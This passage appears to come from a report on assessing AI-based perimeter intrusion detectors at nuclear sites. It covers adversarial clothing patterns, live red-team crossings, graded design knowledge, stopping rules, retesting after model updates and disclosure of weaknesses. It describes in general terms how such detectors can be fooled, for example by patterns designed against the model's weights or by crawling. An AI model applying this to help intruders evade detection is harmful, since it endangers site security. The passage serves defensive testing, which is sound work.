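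Failing a combination at this stage does not rule the product out. A system that detects 98 percent of crossings would fail any one combination about 23 percent of the time, so it would probably fail three or four of the 15 by chance. The team uses the failures to decide where to focus its outdoor testing.

The team digitally adds four versions of clothing to the recorded walks: one ordinary, one with a random pattern and two with adversarial patterns. It counts whole crossings rather than individual frames.

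Using the same walks for every version makes a small effect easier to detect. If an adversarial pattern turns eight detected crossings into misses and no misses into detections, chance is an unlikely cause, because eight changes would all go the same way less than 1 percent of the time if the garments did not really differ. Assessors should test the two adversarial patterns on the range even if they fail in simulation, because the simulation could overstate or understate their effect.

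To test printed garments, assessors need a range with the same camera model, lens, mounting height and settings as the site. Several people of different heights wear each garment, in random order, so that a change in the light does not affect one garment more than another. At three minutes each, the 184 walks take about nine hours.

Testers can save time by using a dummy first. *Intrusion Simulation Tools and Performance Testing Techniques* (Miller, 2011) describes one that testers dress to blend in with the background and use on video motion sensors. Testers can use it to find the distances at which a detector's score falls, but it doesn't move like a person or give off body heat.

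Dela Cruz and colleagues also want tests to consider whether someone could plausibly wear or carry the object used in the attack. Testers can ask guards who do not know about the test to describe the people in the video. If they all mention a strange coat, the coat may fool the detector but would probably not get past a guard who checks after another sensor raises an alarm.

**Live attempts.** For ten days, the team tries any approach it likes on the real perimeter. The team carries radios, a safety officer is present, and the guards know about the test. The team must repeat each successful approach at least ten times, because a single success may be luck. If a system detects 98 percent of attempts regardless of approach, a team that tries 50 approaches once each still has a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

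The 46 unannounced crossings, spread over about six weeks of ordinary shifts, then test the cameras, network and guards together. The pass rule is looser because failures can occur at every step. A site passes with at most four failures, which supports a success rate of at least 80 percent for the whole chain. A site with a true success rate of 95 percent would pass about 92 percent of the time.

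Unannounced test crossings can be dangerous where guards carry weapons. Someone in the alarm station has to know the schedule and be able to stop the response at once, while another guard watches for real intruders. The results will probably overstate detection somewhat, because guards miss fewer intruders when intrusions are common.

Simulation cannot replace these timings. In a comparison listed by the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, two commercial tools for simulating attacks on nuclear plants gave similar overall outcomes but could differ significantly in the time the attackers needed.

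### How much the team should know

Sandia saves time by briefing its team fully before the first attack. A team that knows how the tracker joins detections can start with the movements most likely to cause tracking errors, instead of spending days confirming that the cameras work well in daylight. Briefing the team fully also avoids the common mistake of assuming that intruders will never obtain a manual, a former employee's help or a second-hand copy of the product.

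However, a briefed team may find attacks that few real intruders could discover. An operator might then spend money fixing a weakness that can only be exploited with the model's weights, and overlook one near the gate that is easier to exploit. A shared briefing can also lead team members towards the same ideas.

SABER's approach varies how much the test team knows, so the site does not have to choose a single level of knowledge. The site can start with a team that knows only what is visible from outside, let it buy the product after a few days, and give it the full design at the end. The team has to receive the information in this order because it cannot forget what it has already learned.

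Suppose the team gets through in two of 60 attempts using only what an outsider could know, three of 60 with its own copy of the product, and 20 of 60 with the full design. Most of the site's protection then depends on keeping the design and settings secret, so the site should control documents that describe them as carefully as its keys. If the team had already got through in 20 of 60 attempts with only an outsider's knowledge, secrecy would have helped little. Some of the improvement between rounds will come from practice, though, and assessors can estimate how much by giving a second team the full design from the start.

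If a vendor refuses to share its model, the assessor can still run gray-box tests on a purchased copy. The report should then state that nobody designed a pattern against the model itself, which would have been a harder test.

### When to stop searching

No number of failed attacks proves that a system has no weakness. Russell's plan allows several rounds of attacks but does not specify what result should end them, so the schedule and budget will probably determine when testing stops. This is a reasonable way to run a project, but readers of the final report won't know whether the team stopped because it had no more attacks to try or because it ran out of time.

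If 100 attempts in a row fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is at most about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This holds only if the next attempt is like the previous 100, so it does not apply to an intruder who tries a new method.

Two teams that work separately can provide a rough estimate of what remains. If they find a and b weaknesses, of which m are the same, then

estimated total = a × b / m

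Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses and the other finds six, with four in common. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The teams have found ten different weaknesses, so about two remain. If they had only one in common, the estimate would be 48, and stopping the tests would be hard to justify. The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses first, which increases the overlap.

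The operator should set the stopping rule before the tests begin. It could require both teams to test for at least ten days and to go three days in a row without finding a new repeatable way through. The report can then state the effort, for example "two teams of four, ten days each, with full design knowledge", which is more useful to another assessor than a statement that the system resisted attack.

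### Retesting after an update

Sandia's rule of repeating the baseline after every software change is a sensible minimum, but the baseline is too small to reveal a moderate drop in detection. If a change cut the detection rate for crawlers to 90 percent, there would still be about a 31 percent chance that all 11 drags of the sphere caused alarms. The baseline also does not repeat the attacks that worked before, so it cannot show whether the fix stopped them.

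Testing on recorded footage is more sensitive because the old and new versions can process the same crossings. Suppose the old version misses six walkers and three crawlers, and the new version misses one walker and seven crawlers. Total misses fall from nine to eight, so a vendor could truthfully call this an improvement, even though crawling past the cameras has become easier.

How much to repeat depends on what changed:

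| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model weights | Recorded footage, all earlier successful attacks, new patterns designed on the new model, and a series of live crossings |
| New threshold or alarm rule | Recorded footage, all earlier successful attacks, and a new count of unwanted alarms |
| New camera, lens or compression setting | Newly recorded footage, printed samples, and live crossings in that camera's zone |
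| Repair with the same parts and software | Live crossings in the affected zone |

Without new patterns, an ordinary update could look like a successful defence, because the old patterns may not transfer to the new weights.

Horowitz describes two schedules in US nuclear guidance for testing after installation. Under the first, the site runs a quick check of each zone every week and a performance test every six months. The performance test targets the zone's weakest spot, using the intrusion method most likely to succeed there. The system must detect every attempt, with at least 30 attempts made. Under the second, the site runs one performance test a week and needs at least 50 detections in 52 weeks.

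The second schedule covers all seasons, but 50 detections in 52 attempts support a detection probability of only about 88 percent, compared with 90 percent for 30 detections in 30 attempts. The schedule also assumes that the system stays the same. If the vendor updates the detector partway through the year, the results combine two different products. Horowitz notes that sites on this schedule still need traditional performance tests after repairs or outages. A new detector can change performance more than a repair does.

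Both schedules depend on someone knowing the weakest spot and the best way to exploit it. A vulnerability assessment can identify both, and the routine tests can then check year after year whether the weakness has returned. For new kinds of system, a draft revision of the guidance would also require testing by a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, before the NRC considers them.

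This testing works only if the vendor discloses software changes. The purchase contract should require notice of every update, give the operator time to test it, and allow a return to the previous version. Delaying an urgent security fix can leave a known cyber weakness open, so the operator may have to install it first and post extra guards until the test crossings are complete.

### Secrecy against shared learning

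Sandia's plan treats the number of attacks and detections as unclassified. A description of an attack together with its result may be classified, and any vulnerabilities the team finds probably will be. Russell therefore expected a main report with controlled distribution and possibly a classified appendix.

Management Sciences, the small company that wrote DMA's code, has no security clearances, so its programmers might not be allowed to learn what they have to fix. Sandia planned to discuss the problem with its classification office and the Department of Energy early in the project.

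The case for keeping weaknesses secret is stronger for perimeter detection systems than for most software. A phone maker can send a fix to millions of devices overnight, but a site may need months to move a camera, buy a radar or test a new detector. During that time, anyone who reads about the weakness could exploit it at every site with the same product. An intruder needs only one method that works, and a detailed account would save him the risk of testing it himself.

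However, secrecy also keeps the information from people who would use it to protect their sites. If one operator learns that a product misses people in certain conditions and tells nobody, other customers keep relying on it. Buyers can't compare products, and vendors have less reason to pay for improvements. Assessors at each site must find the same weaknesses again, and some will miss them. Secrecy may not stop a capable intruder, who can buy the product and read published research on similar detectors.

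US nuclear security already has some arrangements between full secrecy and open publication. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program (2024) describes Department of Energy design references, including one on vulnerability assessment, that have limited distribution but would be available on request once the NRC has reviewed and approved them. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* presents combined results for the country's plants, so the public can see overall results without learning which fences are weak.

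The NRC also requires a plant to protect itself while it corrects a finding, for example with additional armed staff. Disclosing a weakness puts a site at less risk if a patrol already covers it.

Other customers usually need to know that a weakness exists, which software versions have it, in what conditions it appears and what to do until the vendor fixes it. They rarely need the exact pattern, route or movement that exploits it. An assessor can therefore give the full method to the vendor and to a body such as the NRC or NPSA, and send a shorter warning to every customer within days. The vendor should have a fixed deadline for the repair, because agreeing to stay silent indefinitely would remove most of the pressure on the vendor to fix the weakness.

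Even the short warning carries some risk, because an intruder could use "misses slow movement in warm weather", and a warning sent to hundreds of customers will eventually leak. But without the conditions, the warning would not help a guard decide when to send an extra patrol. For a widely sold product, the risk of a leak is probably smaller than the risk of leaving most users unaware. For a system installed at one or two sites, few others would benefit from the warning, so keeping the details secret makes more sense.
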